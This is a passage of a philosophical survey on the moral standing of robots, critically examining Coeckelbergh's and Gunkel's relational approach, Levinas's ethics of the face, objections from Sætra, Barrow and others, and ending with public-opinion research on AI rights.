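Coeckelbergh noticed that existing arguments placed the source of moral consideration either in the robot, as the properties approach does, or in people. On an indirect approach, which places it in people, they should treat a robot well because, for example, kindness is a virtue or the robot belongs to a neighbour. He thought the argument from virtue required too little of people. If the point of being kind to robots is to become a kinder person, looking after one pet robot might be practice enough, and its owner could treat other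 robots as he liked. Coeckelbergh also doubted that an argument based entirely on the good of the person giving the consideration was really a moral one.

He proposed that the source lies in the relation between person and robot. His proposal has four parts:

1. Moral consideration is *extrinsic*. People give it to an entity within social relations, and the entity does not carry it from one setting to the next.
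2. An entity's features still matter, but as *apparent features*, meaning features as people experience them in a relation.
3. This experience depends on the person and the context. A child and an engineer may experience the same robot differently, and the engineer may experience it differently at home and in the laboratory.
4. The relations form part of a *social ecology*, in which humans and non-humans depend on one another and adapt to one another.

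The second part draws on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that studies things as they appear in experience. Coeckelbergh took from it the idea that nobody has direct access to a robot as it is in itself. Someone deciding how to treat a sad-looking robot can therefore consider how it appears to her, which she already knows, instead of asking whether it is really sad. This makes his approach easier to apply, but the robot's appearance may not be the relevant consideration. Similarly, a surgeon's apparent confidence is easier to judge than her patients' recovery rate, but most people would rather know the recovery rate.

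The fourth part extends moral community beyond humans. Coeckelbergh objected that many social philosophers treat society as something individuals set up to serve their own interests. Other philosophers see people as formed by their community but usually count only humans as members. He took ecology as a better model because it studies how different kinds of organism depend on one another. His social ecology could include robots that take part in social life. He left open whether humans, robots and other members have any fixed nature apart from their relations.

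On this view, it makes little sense to ask about the moral standing of robots in general. A Roomba, a bomb-disposal robot and Robovie stand in different relations to the people around them, so they may deserve different treatment. Moral consideration also comes in degrees. Coeckelbergh suggested that some robots might have "soft rights", which would be weaker than human rights and depend on the robot's part in social life. Some animals might have them too.

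He did not say what these would be rights *to*, because he thought nobody could work out the obligations without looking at a particular relation. He also had doubts about calling some rights soft and others hard, because this suggests that the properties approach sets the standard and that relations provide only second-best rights. His approach does not guarantee that any robot will get rights, and he allowed that opponents of robot rights could use it too, as long as they argued from relations.

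The relational approach relies on Coeckelbergh's intuition that taking part in social life earns an entity some moral consideration. But a fruit machine in a pub takes part in social life too. Regulars talk to it, swear at it, and claim to know its moods, yet few of them would think they owed it anything. Coeckelbergh would need to explain why Robovie's part in social life earns it consideration when the fruit machine's does not.

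### What people need before they can ascribe standing

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh warned against turning the 2010 proposal into another checklist, in which one would determine a robot's moral standing by examining its relations instead of its properties. Relations would then become "yet another abstraction", he wrote. In his 2012 book, *Growing Moral Relations*, he had instead asked what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral standing.

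To call a robot a companion, or to deny that it is one, people need a language that contains the word. They also need social arrangements in which a robot could keep someone company, and the technology to make that possible. Coeckelbergh includes spiritual and spatial relations among these conditions. He calls them together a "form of life", a term he borrows from Wittgenstein, and argues that this form of life both enables and limits how people can relate to robots.

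This addition helps explain why a person's response to a robot depends partly on other people. If a nursing home resident treats Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, as her pet, the staff may encourage or discourage her. Either way, they will talk about Paro in words they learned from others. The addition also explains why attitudes to robots change slowly, since a new attitude may require changes in language, technology and daily life.

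But we can know what makes a judgement possible without knowing whether it is right. A court cannot convict anyone of theft without laws, judges and the concept of property. A historian could describe how all of these developed without finding out whether a particular defendant stole a bicycle.

### Why "just a machine" is not neutral

*The Moral Standing of Machines* starts from the puzzle that people with robot pets usually know they own a machine, yet they stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it. Coeckelbergh found it unsatisfying to explain this as irrationality, because that dismisses their experience without helping anyone understand it.

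Coeckelbergh suspected that the word "machine" was part of the problem. Descartes had separated the human soul from the human body, which he grouped with animals and machines. Gunkel argued, and Coeckelbergh agreed, that people have since used the idea of a machine to exclude animals and other things from moral concern. Suppose an engineer feels that a humanoid robot is watching her, then corrects herself and calls it "the machine". In Coeckelbergh's view, she has also taken a moral stance, though her culture makes it seem like plain description.

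He is right about the phrase "just a machine". A gardener who calls a dandelion a weed is identifying the plant and also saying that she doesn't want it there. Similarly, someone who calls a robot *just* a machine is saying that nothing else about it matters, and that claim needs a defence. But the robot still runs on motors and software, just as the plant is still a dandelion whatever the gardener wants. "Companion" isn't neutral either, and companies that sell robots have an obvious reason to prefer it.

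Coeckelbergh did not claim that robots really are companions, and he said his paper made no claim about their moral status. He personally doubted that relations with robots would ever have the full ethical character of relations with other beings, and he thought other concerns, such as animals, were more urgent.

He was more confident about what people learn by living with a robot. He argued that someone who already stands in a relation with a robot does not have to bridge a gap between herself and an unknown object. Much of what she knows is tacit, showing in how she acts even if she cannot put it into words. Such knowledge certainly exists. A nurse who has looked after a man for years may recognise his moods from the way he holds his cup. But someone in a relation can also be deceived, as when a man exchanges love letters with a fraudster for a year and is wrong about almost everything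 that matters in the relation.

In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) applied this way of thinking to the intuition that there may be something wrong with "abusing" a robot. He questioned reasoning about entities' properties from a distance and recommended first trying to understand the issue through philosophical and artistic work.

### Status by declaration

In 2023, Coeckelbergh turned to how words can create facts. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, her words help create the marriage rather than report one that already exists. The philosopher John Searle argued that much of social life depends on such declarations. A banknote is worth 20 dollars because people collectively accept that a certain kind of paper counts as money.

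Coeckelbergh applied this idea to moral status. As Gunkel and Coeckelbergh summarise it, language "co-creates" moral status, which lasts only if people keep performing it. Human rights, for example, mean little in practice where nobody invokes or acts on them.

Coeckelbergh distinguished a weak version of this view from a strong one. The weak version describes how a society comes to treat something as having moral status, and leaves open whether the society is right. The strong version holds that moral status consists only of social facts that people create with their words and actions. He thought the two were hard to keep separate because nobody can reach moral truth except through language. But people also need language to describe volcanoes, which existed before language did, so this need doesn't show that language creates moral status.

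The 2023 view is also hard to reconcile with *The Moral Standing of Machines*, where Coeckelbergh had written that moral standing can "neither be declared nor decided" and has to grow. Both could be right if a single declaration achieves little but thousands of them over many years help moral standing to grow. Declarations would then be one influence among many and would lack the power of the registrar's words, which work because the law gives her authority to marry people. Nobody has comparable authority over moral standing. When Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, few people concluded that it had become wrong to switch Sophia off.

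Human rights, one of Coeckelbergh's main examples, are a problem for the strong version. The Universal Declaration of 1948 influenced how states treat people, as he would expect. But its text refers to recognising rights, not creating them, and its drafters were responding to atrocities against people whose own governments had stripped them of legal protection. If moral standing were only a social fact, it would be hard to explain how those governments had wronged the people they had successfully excluded.

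### One robot in two places

Two imaginary robots of the same model each have wheels, a face and a voice. One works in a care home, where an elderly resident called Margaret has named it Henry. She tells it about her late husband and says good night to it, and the staff have started saying good night to it too. The other moves boxes in a warehouse, where the workers have switched its voice off and call it Unit 14.

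If neither robot feels anything, both someone who bases moral standing on sentience and a defender of the tool view will say that nobody can wrong either of them. Coeckelbergh's approach allows the two robots to differ in moral standing. The staff of the care home might owe Henry some consideration, such as not leaving him face down in a corridor, while the warehouse workers might owe Unit 14 no more than they owe a forklift. If the workers began to chat with Unit 14 and spare it the roughest jobs, its standing might grow.

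If the care home sells Henry to the warehouse, he may lose his moral standing even though nothing inside him changes. That would be outrageous for a guide dog sold to a laboratory, but unremarkable for a wedding ring, which may be precious to a widow and worth only its weight in gold to a pawnbroker. Henry seems more like the ring, which makes his loss of standing less odd. But a thief who takes the ring wrongs the widow, since nobody can wrong a ring.

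If everything the staff owe Henry ends when Margaret and his other friends lose interest in him, they probably owed it to those people all along. This would be an indirect duty, and Coeckelbergh wanted more than that. He would need an example of something the staff owe Henry even if no person would ever know or mind. He declines to specify obligations in advance, which makes it hard to see how his view differs from an indirect one in practice.

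Some people in the care home could be mistaken. If Margaret thinks Henry missed her while she was in hospital, but he was switched off all week, she is wrong about a fact. A new porter who pushes Henry into a cupboard may not realise what the robot means to the residents. The harder case is a nurse who knows all this and still says Henry is just a machine.

Coeckelbergh denies that any way of seeing a robot has priority from the start, but adds that some "may be better than others". He wants people to judge particular cases, and to listen to those who live and work with the robot as well as to scientists and philosophers. If everyone in the care home has had a say and the nurse and Margaret still disagree, his advice does not settle which of them is mistaken, or even whether one of them must be.

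Coeckelbergh sometimes sets the question of standing aside. If an elderly person is very attached to her Paro, a robotic seal, he writes that people need to discuss that relation rather than the robot's moral standing. This is sensible advice for a care home manager, who may want to know whether a resident's daughter has stopped visiting since the robot arrived. But someone who thinks robots are mere tools could give the same advice.

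### Are relations properties in disguise?

How people relate to something depends on its properties. Margaret talks to Henry because he answers her, and nobody in the home talks to the tumble dryer. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argued on these grounds that the relational approach is "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach". Someone who claims to go by relations alone will therefore often give standing to the same beings as before, because people relate most easily to whatever resembles them.

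Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they meant to change the role of properties, not to discard them. They quote the legal scholar Joshua Gellers, who points out that Coeckelbergh left room for properties as they appear to people within a social context. They then make the reverse charge, that the properties approach is itself covertly relational, because they claim people find the qualifying properties only after deciding who matters.

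The first part of this reply is fair. Relations can depend on properties without moral standing being a property. Similarly, a house may fetch a high price because it has a sound roof, but its price is still what somebody will pay, and the same house might fetch nothing on an uninhabited island. Also, Margaret warms to Henry because of his face and voice, and neither Singer nor Regan ever proposed either as the basis of moral standing.

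The second part confuses what causes a response with what justifies it. A teacher who likes a pupil may give her essay a high mark and only then look for merits, but a colleague can still judge whether the essay is good. If it is, its merits justify the mark even though they did not cause it. Similarly, a being's capacity to suffer could justify a response even if it did not cause that response.

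To avoid this conclusion, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have to deny that the second teacher has anything to check. They appeal to Kant, arguing that what a thing is in itself is "forever inaccessible" and that people project onto it whatever they think they find there. But the researchers in Seattle knew that someone was operating Robovie, and the children who denied it were wrong. Even if the operator is also only an appearance, as a follower of Kant could say, some appearances evidently rest on better information than others. A defender of the properties approach can then ask how Henry appears to those who have investigated most carefully whether he feels anything.

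Sætra also asks which robots a relation covers. Someone who becomes attached to a particular Paro may acquire responsibilities towards that one, but this gives no standing to the Paro in the next room. If it is enough that people *could* form a relation with any Paro, then every Paro has standing because of what it is like, which is the properties approach again. Coeckelbergh could answer that relations do not have to be between two individuals. In a home where everybody treats these robots as pets, a new Paro might already have a place when it comes out of the box, much as a baby has a place in its family before it is born. This avoids Sætra's dilemma, but it makes the robot's standing depend on local custom.

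Sætra's other examples are a child's security blanket and the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, which a man stranded on an island treats as a friend. If the man's experience is enough to confer moral standing, the volleyball has it, which Sætra considers absurd. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which relations count and on what grounds. A relational author might exclude the volleyball because it never responds to the man. But the ability to respond is a property, and the fruit machine in the pub also has it.

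### Milder and more radical critics

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts more of the relational account than Sætra does. In a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote from his 2020 book *Humans and Robots*, he says Gunkel is "probably right" that people do not usually establish what properties another being has and then work out how to treat it. But Nyholm thinks that properties, especially mental ones, help determine which treatment is appropriate.

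A father picks up his crying baby without first asking whether babies are conscious. It still matters whether the baby is hungry, in pain or tired, because each calls for a different response. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give Nyholm the same answer they give Sætra, that he wrongly assumes they want to get rid of properties. But Nyholm has already accepted their order of explanation. His point is about what makes a response appropriate, and repeating that the response came first does not answer it.

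Other critics complain that Coeckelbergh has not gone far enough. Abootaleb Safdari, who proposes a different kind of relationalism, argued in 2025 that Coeckelbergh's version is "superficial" because it risks slipping back into the properties approach that it was supposed to replace. Writing out the reasoning about Henry shows why someone might think so:

1. Anything that appears, within a relation, to have a certain property deserves some moral consideration.
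2. Henry appears to Margaret to have that property.
3. So Henry deserves some moral consideration.

This is the same inference that Coeckelbergh criticised, with "appears to have" in place of "has". The change makes the second line easier to establish, since we can ask Margaret, but it makes the first harder to believe, because people usually stop helping someone once they learn that he only appeared to be in need. Coeckelbergh's later work is less open to this objection, because it studies how people come to ascribe standing and offers no such inference, but it also gives less guidance on how to treat Henry.

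Anna Puzio made a related complaint in 2024, asking whether the approach was "not relational enough" and proposing an eco-relational approach to robot ethics. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh list her among those extending relational thinking to the environment. Gellers replied with a commentary, *Not Ecological Enough* (2024), and as its title suggests, he wanted to go further in the same direction.

Considering more relations would not necessarily help Henry. If the mine that supplied the metal for his battery polluted a river, he is related to that river too. Someone who takes that relation as seriously as Margaret's fondness for him might conclude that the care home should never have bought him.

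### The charge of relativism

Suppose Henry's model is popular in two countries. In one, people treat these robots as members of the household, and in the other they throw them out when the battery fails. If standing depends on how people relate to robots, each country seems to be right about its own robots. Critics including Müller, Mosakas and Puzio argue that the relational approach may lead to such inconsistent moral judgements because it has no fixed criteria.

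In reply, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that relativism can mean that people have to set their standards together and keep renewing them, rather than that they have none. They also adopt what Charles Ess calls ethical pluralism, in which different cultures interpret shared norms differently. Finally, they follow Coeckelbergh's argument that moral status becomes a social fact once people have established it. No individual can change it at will, just as nobody can make a 20-dollar note worth 50 dollars by insisting on it.

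The appeal to social facts answers the charge that each individual can decide who has moral standing. A nurse who dislikes Henry could not abolish his standing by herself. But the appeal does not answer the more serious charge that a whole society can decide this. In societies with legal slavery, the inferior status of slaves was also a social fact that no individual could easily change. Scott's cooperative standards do not help much here, because slaves had no say in setting them, and pigs and robots have no say either.

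Pluralism works well for some disagreements, such as when one family buries its dead and another cremates them, both out of respect. Slavery is different because it was not a way of showing respect to slaves. To call it wrong, a pluralist needs a shared norm that slave owners were violating. An obvious candidate is that people should not make others suffer for their own profit, but that norm is based on the capacity to suffer.

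Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that people are also limited to statements about moral status that make sense within their community. This limit can protect existing moral standing, since few people today would listen to a claim that some humans have no moral status. But it also protects existing exclusions. Many people once found the abolition of slavery absurd, and Gunkel himself complains that people dismiss robot rights as unthinkable.

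The relational critique also draws on the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who distinguishes relativism from the "perspectivism" he found in Amerindian traditions. On his account, perspectivism means that relations are themselves what people can know the truth about, not that truth varies with the observer. This may help us think about what Henry is to Margaret and to the nurse, but it does not tell the manager whether to let the nurse lock him in a cupboard.

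Coeckelbergh has accepted that his view may involve a form of cultural relativism. He also considered limiting it to a description of how moral status varies, without claiming that it ought to vary. This would avoid the objection but remove the conflict with the tool view. Bryson could agree that societies construct the status of robots differently and still argue that all of them should treat robots as tools.

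### A being to whom nobody relates

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, describes the underlying disagreement as between realism and social relationism. Realists hold that a being's moral status is closely tied to whether it can consciously experience satisfaction or suffering, and that both its status and its experience are objective. Social relationists, as Torrance defines the position, deny that either is objective. Torrance thought the two sides could settle much of their disagreement, but that a considerable part would remain.

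It is possible to make one of these denials without the other. Someone might accept that whether Unit 14 suffers is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and still hold that its moral standing depends on how people relate to it. This position avoids the implausible idea that a robot's pain begins when people start to believe in it, but it implies that a robot could be in agony and have no moral standing.

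Imagine that Unit 14 can suffer because of some accident in its design. Its voice is off, nobody suspects that it can suffer, and the workers treat it like a shelf on wheels. A realist would say that they are harming a being that counts morally, though they may be blameless, since they have no way of knowing. It is less clear what a relational author should say.

One reply is that Unit 14 does stand in relations, because people bought it, use it and profit from it. Coeckelbergh makes a similar point about animals, whose lives are connected to ours through what we eat, whether or not we think about them. He can therefore criticise the relation between the workers and the robot even if nobody has grown fond of it. But he has to say what is wrong with that relation. Nobody objects when the workers relate to an ordinary forklift truck in much the same way, and the obvious difference is that Unit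 14 suffers.

The problem is plainer when we remove the remaining relations. Suppose an automated factory builds a robot that can feel pain and seals it in a container that everyone forgets. Coeckelbergh allows that people can relate to something in imagination, so a relational author might say that we relate to the robot by thinking about it. But we can also think about a forgotten corkscrew, and that does not give it moral standing. If a hiker opened the container and found the robot in pain, most people would say she had discovered something that already mattered before she arrived.

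A better reply for the relational view is that nobody has a duty to help the robot until the hiker opens the container, because nobody is in a position to help before then. The encounter gives her a duty that other people do not have, just as someone who comes across a drowning child has a duty that people miles away do not. This is plausible, but it uses relations only to explain who owes something to the robot, not why the robot is the kind of thing to which anyone could owe anything.

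Some relational authors already accept combining relations with properties. According to Sætra, Gellers argued in 2020 that his own relational approach had to rely partly on properties, even though this brought back some of the problems of relying on them.

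## Levinas and the robot as an other

Gunkel reaches the relational view through Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995), a French philosopher born in Lithuania. Levinas held that obligation begins when one person meets another, before either has worked out what the other is. He was writing about people, so Gunkel needs the account to be right about them and also to work for machines.

### What Levinas meant by the face

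"First philosophy" is the traditional name for metaphysics or theology, which philosophers took to underlie every other inquiry. On this view, we find out what exists and then decide how to treat it. Levinas put ethics first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* explains that he described the encounter with another person rather than formulating an ethical theory. He thought this encounter gives rise to responsibility before any reflection. For example, a man who sees a stranger stumble on a station platform puts out an arm without first establishing that she is conscious and inferring that he ought to help.

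Levinas called what confronts us in such an encounter the face, meaning someone who is exposed to me and whom I could kill. In *Ethics and Infinity* (1982), a series of radio conversations, he said that the best way to meet someone is not even to notice the colour of their eyes, because a person who notes eye colour is studying an object. He also distinguished the face from the facts in a passport and from social positions, such as being a professor or somebody's son. Levinas thought that the other's exposure already forbids me to kill them. He knew that this prohibition does not prevent murder, since the Nazis had killed his family in Lithuania while he was a prisoner of war. But he held that murderers violate a demand that was already there, whatever they believed their victims to be.

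On this account, people can have duties without first solving the problem of other minds. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014) go further in *Facing Animals*, writing that Levinas makes the problem a condition of ethics. Levinas thought that there is always more to other people than I know, and that this is part of what makes them other.

Levinas convincingly describes how obligation often feels, which is nothing like reaching the conclusion of an argument. His description is weaker evidence about what obligation depends on, because people can respond to a need without thinking about the facts that create it, as the man on the platform helps the stranger without thinking about gravity.

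### From people to animals

Levinas was hesitant to say that animals have a face. In an interview published in 1988, he conceded that one cannot entirely deny a face to a dog, but he gave priority to the human face and said he did not know whether a snake had one. He had also written about Bobby, a stray dog who greeted the Jewish prisoners in his camp with delight when the people around them no longer treated them as human. The story is about how Bobby responded to the prisoners, and Levinas did not ask what they owed the dog.

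Derrida complained that Levinas, like Descartes, saw the animal as a machine that does not speak. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel agree, and argue that nothing in Levinas's account justifies excluding animals. If the other's demand comes before any knowledge of what the other is, nobody can first check that the other is human. They quote the philosopher Matthew Calarco, who concluded that since we do not know where the face begins and ends, we must allow that "anything might take on a face".

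This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Levinas to exclude animals from moral concern. But it does not follow that anything can make a demand. I can feel a bite before I know what bit me, even though only something with a mouth can bite. Similarly, a demand might reach us before we know anything about its source, even though only certain kinds of beings could make one.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel warn that asking whether an animal *has* a face turns the face into one more property to look for. They ask instead under what conditions a particular animal can *take on* a face, and find three: personal relationships, language and place. Farming families often forbid children to name the animals they are going to eat, because it is hard to slaughter an animal that has a name. English speakers call the meat pork rather than pig. A pet lives in the house, while an industrial farm keeps so many animals,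 and in such conditions, that the workers could hardly form a relationship with any of them.

These are good observations about what makes people notice animals. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel add that their analysis does not by itself advance "a straightforward normative position", and does not imply that anyone should treat farm animals more personally. A vegetarian could cite the rule about naming as proof that people avoid facing what they are doing, while a farmer could cite it as sensible advice for keeping children from getting upset.

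Their most serious example is that the Nazis replaced the names of concentration camp prisoners with numbers, which helped make the killing possible. But the numbers did not reduce what the guards owed the prisoners, so names can only help people recognise an obligation that has some other source. Levinas would certainly have agreed, but this leaves open what the source is for a pig or a robot.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel end with dolphins, which they say a 2013 Indian law declared "non-human persons". Research on dolphins' intelligence could justify this status, but they prefer to explain it by the long history in which people got to know dolphins and dolphins gradually took on a face. Both accounts could be true, since people may have learned how intelligent dolphins are by spending time with them. In their notice against dolphin shows, the Indian authorities themselves cited scientists who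 had argued from the animals' intelligence.

### From animals to robots

*Facing Animals* says little about robots, but Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) found its position significant for ethics more broadly, and the position is easy to extend to machines. Descartes excluded animals from moral concern by comparing them to clocks. Defenders of animals such as Tom Regan replied that animals, unlike clocks, are conscious, an argument that still excluded machines. Someone who thinks Descartes had already gone wrong by asking what animals were before responding to them has no reason to extend moral concern only to animals.

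Gunkel acknowledges that this goes beyond Levinas. According to Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, he admits that scholars of Levinas take the other to be human, and that even a revised reading will tend to marginalise "any kind of technological other". He describes his own version as "in excess of Levinas". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people meet a robot in a social situation, they have to respond to it.
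2. They have to do so before they know what it is in itself.
3. The properties they later mention, such as having or lacking feelings, serve to justify the response they have already made.
4. So nobody is entitled to rule out in advance that a robot could be an other.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's conclusion is modest because they do not claim that any robot *is* an other. They draw on the philosopher Slavoj Žižek for the third step, but a reason found late can still be a good one, as with the merits of the pupil's essay.

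The second step is less plausible for robots than for strangers or animals. We know almost nothing about a stranger we have just met. Someone who buys a Jibo has read the advertisement, compared prices and unpacked it, so even if she doesn't know everything about it, she knows far more about what it is than she will ever know about a snake. Gunkel can reply that knowing how a robot works is different from knowing what it is in an encounter, but then the mystery lies in the encounter rather than in the robot.

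### Neither person nor thing

In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel questions the division between persons and things. It dates back at least to the Roman jurist Gaius, who sorted the law into persons, things and actions. A person can own things and be wronged, whereas a thing can only be owned. Anyone who accepts this division has to classify robots as one or the other, and Gunkel wants to dismantle it so that nobody has to choose. He also draws on Indigenous traditions in which people can be kin to machines.

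In Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's description of the book, a robot's moral and legal standing should depend on its role in human society instead of on the division. Lawyers could apply this standard. For example, a hospital could have one set of rules for a robot that sits with patients and another for a robot that carries laundry.

Roles fit badly with Levinas, however, because he set aside roles such as being a professor or somebody's son to explain what the face is. My obligation to a waiter does not come from his usefulness as a waiter, and I would owe him no less if the restaurant sacked him. Basing a companion robot's standing on its job is no longer an ethics of the face, because the robot could lose that standing when moved to the laundry, as Henry could when sold to the warehouse.

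Giving up the division between persons and things may also change less than it appears to. Since 1990, the German civil code has stated that animals are not things, but it still applies the rules for things to them unless another law provides otherwise. A separate animal protection law protects dogs from cruelty, and to write it, lawmakers had to decide what dogs need. If a robot were neither a person nor a thing, lawmakers would still have to decide what, if anything, people may not do to it.

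### Does having to respond mean owing something?

Danaher suspected Gunkel of using "obligated to respond" in two senses, being compelled by circumstances and having a duty. If ignoring a robot counts as a response, then people do always have to respond, but nobody could fail to do so. If ignoring it does not count, then the claim that people always have to respond is false as a description, since people sometimes ignore robots.

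Gunkel is right that an obligation can come before knowledge. A woman who hears knocking at her door on a freezing night ought to check who is there, even though she doesn't yet know whether the sound comes from a lost walker or a loose shutter. She would owe a walker shelter, but she would owe a shutter nothing and would not have wronged it by staying in bed. She has a duty to check because there might be a walker outside who could freeze.

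Gunkel could answer that nobody ever settles the matter with a real other, because the other always exceeds what we find. Levinas believed this about people. But to apply it to robots, we would need some reason to think there is more to a particular robot than its engineers have found, and whether there is more is a question about the robot itself.

Many robots are more like a shutter fitted with a motor to make it knock as a person would. On the first night, the woman should still get up to check the door, but once she has found the motor, the knocking gives her no reason to go again. A designed appearance can therefore create a duty to investigate, at least for someone who does not know about the design. It is hard to see how it could do more without some further fact about the thing itself.

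Levinas gives little support to anyone who argues from a robot's appearance that it is an other. If the face in his sense is not a matter of eyes and mouths, a manufacturer cannot give a robot one by adding them. The experiments in which people flinched at Pleo's cries are about how people react to cues, which was not Levinas's subject. In the Seattle study, the human operator rather than the robot was addressing the children through Robovie's protests about the closet.

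Relational authors can reply that people have often dismissed a cry as mere mechanism when it suited them. A memoir from seventeenth-century France describes followers of Descartes who beat dogs and compared their cries to the noise of a spring. It is reasonable to distrust anyone who is quick to explain away a plea. But those men were wrong because the dogs were in pain, and they would have learned this if they had looked at the dogs more honestly.

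### Could a toaster face us?

If anything at all might take on a face in Levinas's sense, then a toaster might. Gunkel has said that corkscrews and lawn mowers will remain tools, so he presumably expects the same of toasters. In practice, few people feel answerable to a toaster.

But suppose a boy names the family toaster Gerald, says good morning to it and objects when his father calls Gerald "it". The toaster now meets the conditions in *Facing Animals*, because it has a name, a place in the home and a personal relationship. When its heating element fails, the father throws it away. Either he has wronged the toaster, which almost nobody will believe, or something can meet the conditions without being owed anything. If it can, the conditions explain how a thing comes to *seem* like an other, and Gunkel needs another way to tell which of these things really are.

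He would probably reject the request, because a test that sorted others from non-others in advance would be another properties approach. Calarco advises keeping the possibility permanently open. That is good advice, but nobody can keep an equally open mind about every object. People have to decide where to look more carefully, and they will look first at whatever seems likely to have a point of view. The weaker claim that people should be slow to declare the question closed for new kinds of machine would survive this objection, and a philosopher who bases standing on sentience could agree with it.

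### Are humans still the judges?

One of Gunkel's main objections to the properties approach is that it is anthropocentric, or centred on humans. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel make this charge even against defenders of animals such as Singer and Regan. Singer starts from the badness of human suffering and looks for something similar in other creatures, so Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think he considers others only so far as they are "just like us".

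Sætra replies that the relational approach is anthropocentric too. In what he calls *ethical* anthropocentrism, only humans matter morally, or they matter far more than anything else. In *axiological* anthropocentrism, other things can matter, but only because humans find value in them. The relational approach avoids the ethical kind, since it can grant moral standing to robots and rivers. But it makes a robot's standing depend on how humans perceive and treat it, so Sætra classes it as axiological anthropocentrism and calls it "neo-anthropocentrism".

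Gunkel had objected that in Darling's proposal to protect robots, "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things". Sætra also thinks this objection applies equally to Gunkel. Relational theories about animals and about care usually require some mutuality, so what happens in the animal or the patient counts. In the version for robots, he argues, what happens in the robot seems not to matter, which makes the relation oddly one-sided.

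Barrow objects that the relational approach still leaves the decision to humans. Gunkel had protested that humans act as "both judge and jury" on which beings count as persons. Barrow answers that relational authors give up explicit criteria, but a human still assesses each case and also controls the evidence, because people choose whether to invite a robot into their homes. Coeckelbergh had noticed the problem himself in his review of *The Machine Question*, where he wrote that Gunkel wanted to escape human domination and yet "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

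Sætra's objection is more damaging than Barrow's. Humans apply every moral view they hold, so being a judge is not much of a fault. Singer judges whether pigs suffer, but he can be wrong because their suffering does not depend on his judgment. Sætra objects that the relational view has nothing beyond human responses that could make those responses wrong.

Gunkel's best answer is to hold to Levinas's own view, in which the other interrupts me and calls me to account, rather than receiving its standing from me. If a robot could do that, its standing would come from its demand and not from my reaction to it. Someone who felt nothing would be failing to hear a demand that existed anyway.

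A demand that exists whether or not anyone responds would meet Sætra's objection, but it would not arise from how people relate to robots, and we can ask why this robot can make it when a toaster cannot. It also conflicts with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 chapter, where moral status depends on "how we decide to respond", because people cannot decide whether such a demand exists. The chapter lists avoiding anthropocentric bias among the strengths of the relational approach. It replies to Sætra's other charge, that relations are really properties, but not to this objection.

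Gunkel could also accept the label. Sætra does not think anthropocentrism is always bad, and he suggests that relational authors might do better to defend a weak form of it openly. They would then have to withdraw the complaint against Singer, or explain why starting from human suffering is worse than starting from human encounters.

### What to do in a particular case

Barrow also objects that judging case by case gives people too little guidance. If a being has moral standing, he argues, everyone has a reason not to harm it. On the relational view, only those who have a relationship with the being seem to have that reason. He asks on what grounds a family could condemn a stranger who mistreats their Jibo, if the stranger has no relation to the robot or to them. He makes the same point about Boomer, a military robot. Soldiers reportedly held a funeral for it and awarded it two medals, but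 to soldiers who had never served with it, Boomer was one of many identical machines.

Gunkel might say that the stranger has a relation to Jibo, since he is standing in front of it with a hammer. For Levinas, an encounter does not require a shared history, and a stranger on a platform is as much an other as a brother is. But the man with the hammer may feel no demand. If he has an obligation to Jibo anyway, Jibo's standing does not depend on his response. If he has none, the family can complain only about their property and their feelings, and a defender of the tool view would accept those complaints too.

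Ethical pluralism, Gunkel's reply to the charge of relativism, does not help much here. Barrow, following Mosakas, points out that pluralists normally accept several basic values and then argue about how to apply them. Gunkel refuses to fix any values before the encounter. If he named even one that could settle a dispute between two people who see the same robot differently, he would reintroduce a general criterion.

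Barrow overstates the contrast between Gunkel's approach and the properties approach. He writes that we can simply use the criteria of the properties approach to determine whether a being has standing, and so how to act. But a farmer who knows that a pig has moral standing still doesn't know whether he may keep it in a shed. Deciding case by case also doesn't have to be arbitrary. Judges do it, but they can explain why one case resembles another, and an appeal court can correct their mistakes. Gunkel has not said which resemblances between encounters should count.

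Coeckelbergh and Gunkel partly concede the point. They write that being unable to settle who the other is may be a practical problem for people who have to decide, for instance, what to eat, but perhaps not so much a problem for moral theory. They also doubt that any final argument could settle the question of animals. They may be right, but useful advice doesn't require a final argument, and a care home writing rules for its robots also has a practical problem to solve.

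Levinas had an answer to conflicts between obligations that relational authors could use. He noticed that there is never only one other. As soon as a third person appears, I have to compare people's claims, and he thought that justice, law and the need for knowledge arise at this point. A childminder who hears a baby crying in one room and a robot calling for help in the next has to choose, and Levinas would let her compare their claims. She will go to the baby, and if asked why, she will say that the baby might be hurt, which is a statement about what babies are like.

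## Surveys and judgement studies of robots' moral standing

The childminder's answer is imaginary, but researchers have put similar questions to real people. Some have surveyed the public about whether AI systems deserve rights or protection. Others have shown people a robot, varied the scene and measured whether their moral judgements changed. These researchers asked about moral standing directly, whereas those who ran most of the experiments on hesitation and empathy had to infer people's views of it from their behaviour.

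Summaries of this research differ on what drives people's answers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, cite a growing body of work in which judgements about a thing's moral status depend strongly on whether people believe it has experiences. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) attributes such judgements more to emotion than to rational analysis, citing the distress people feel when someone harms an AI system they have bonded with. Both explanations could be right, since people who grow fond of a robot may also come to believe that it has feelings.

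### Public opinion

In June 2026, a polling firm questioned 2,585 people in the United States on a range of political issues. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought people should always treat AI as a tool controlled by humans. Another 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Support for rights was highest among Black respondents (24%) and young adults (21%).

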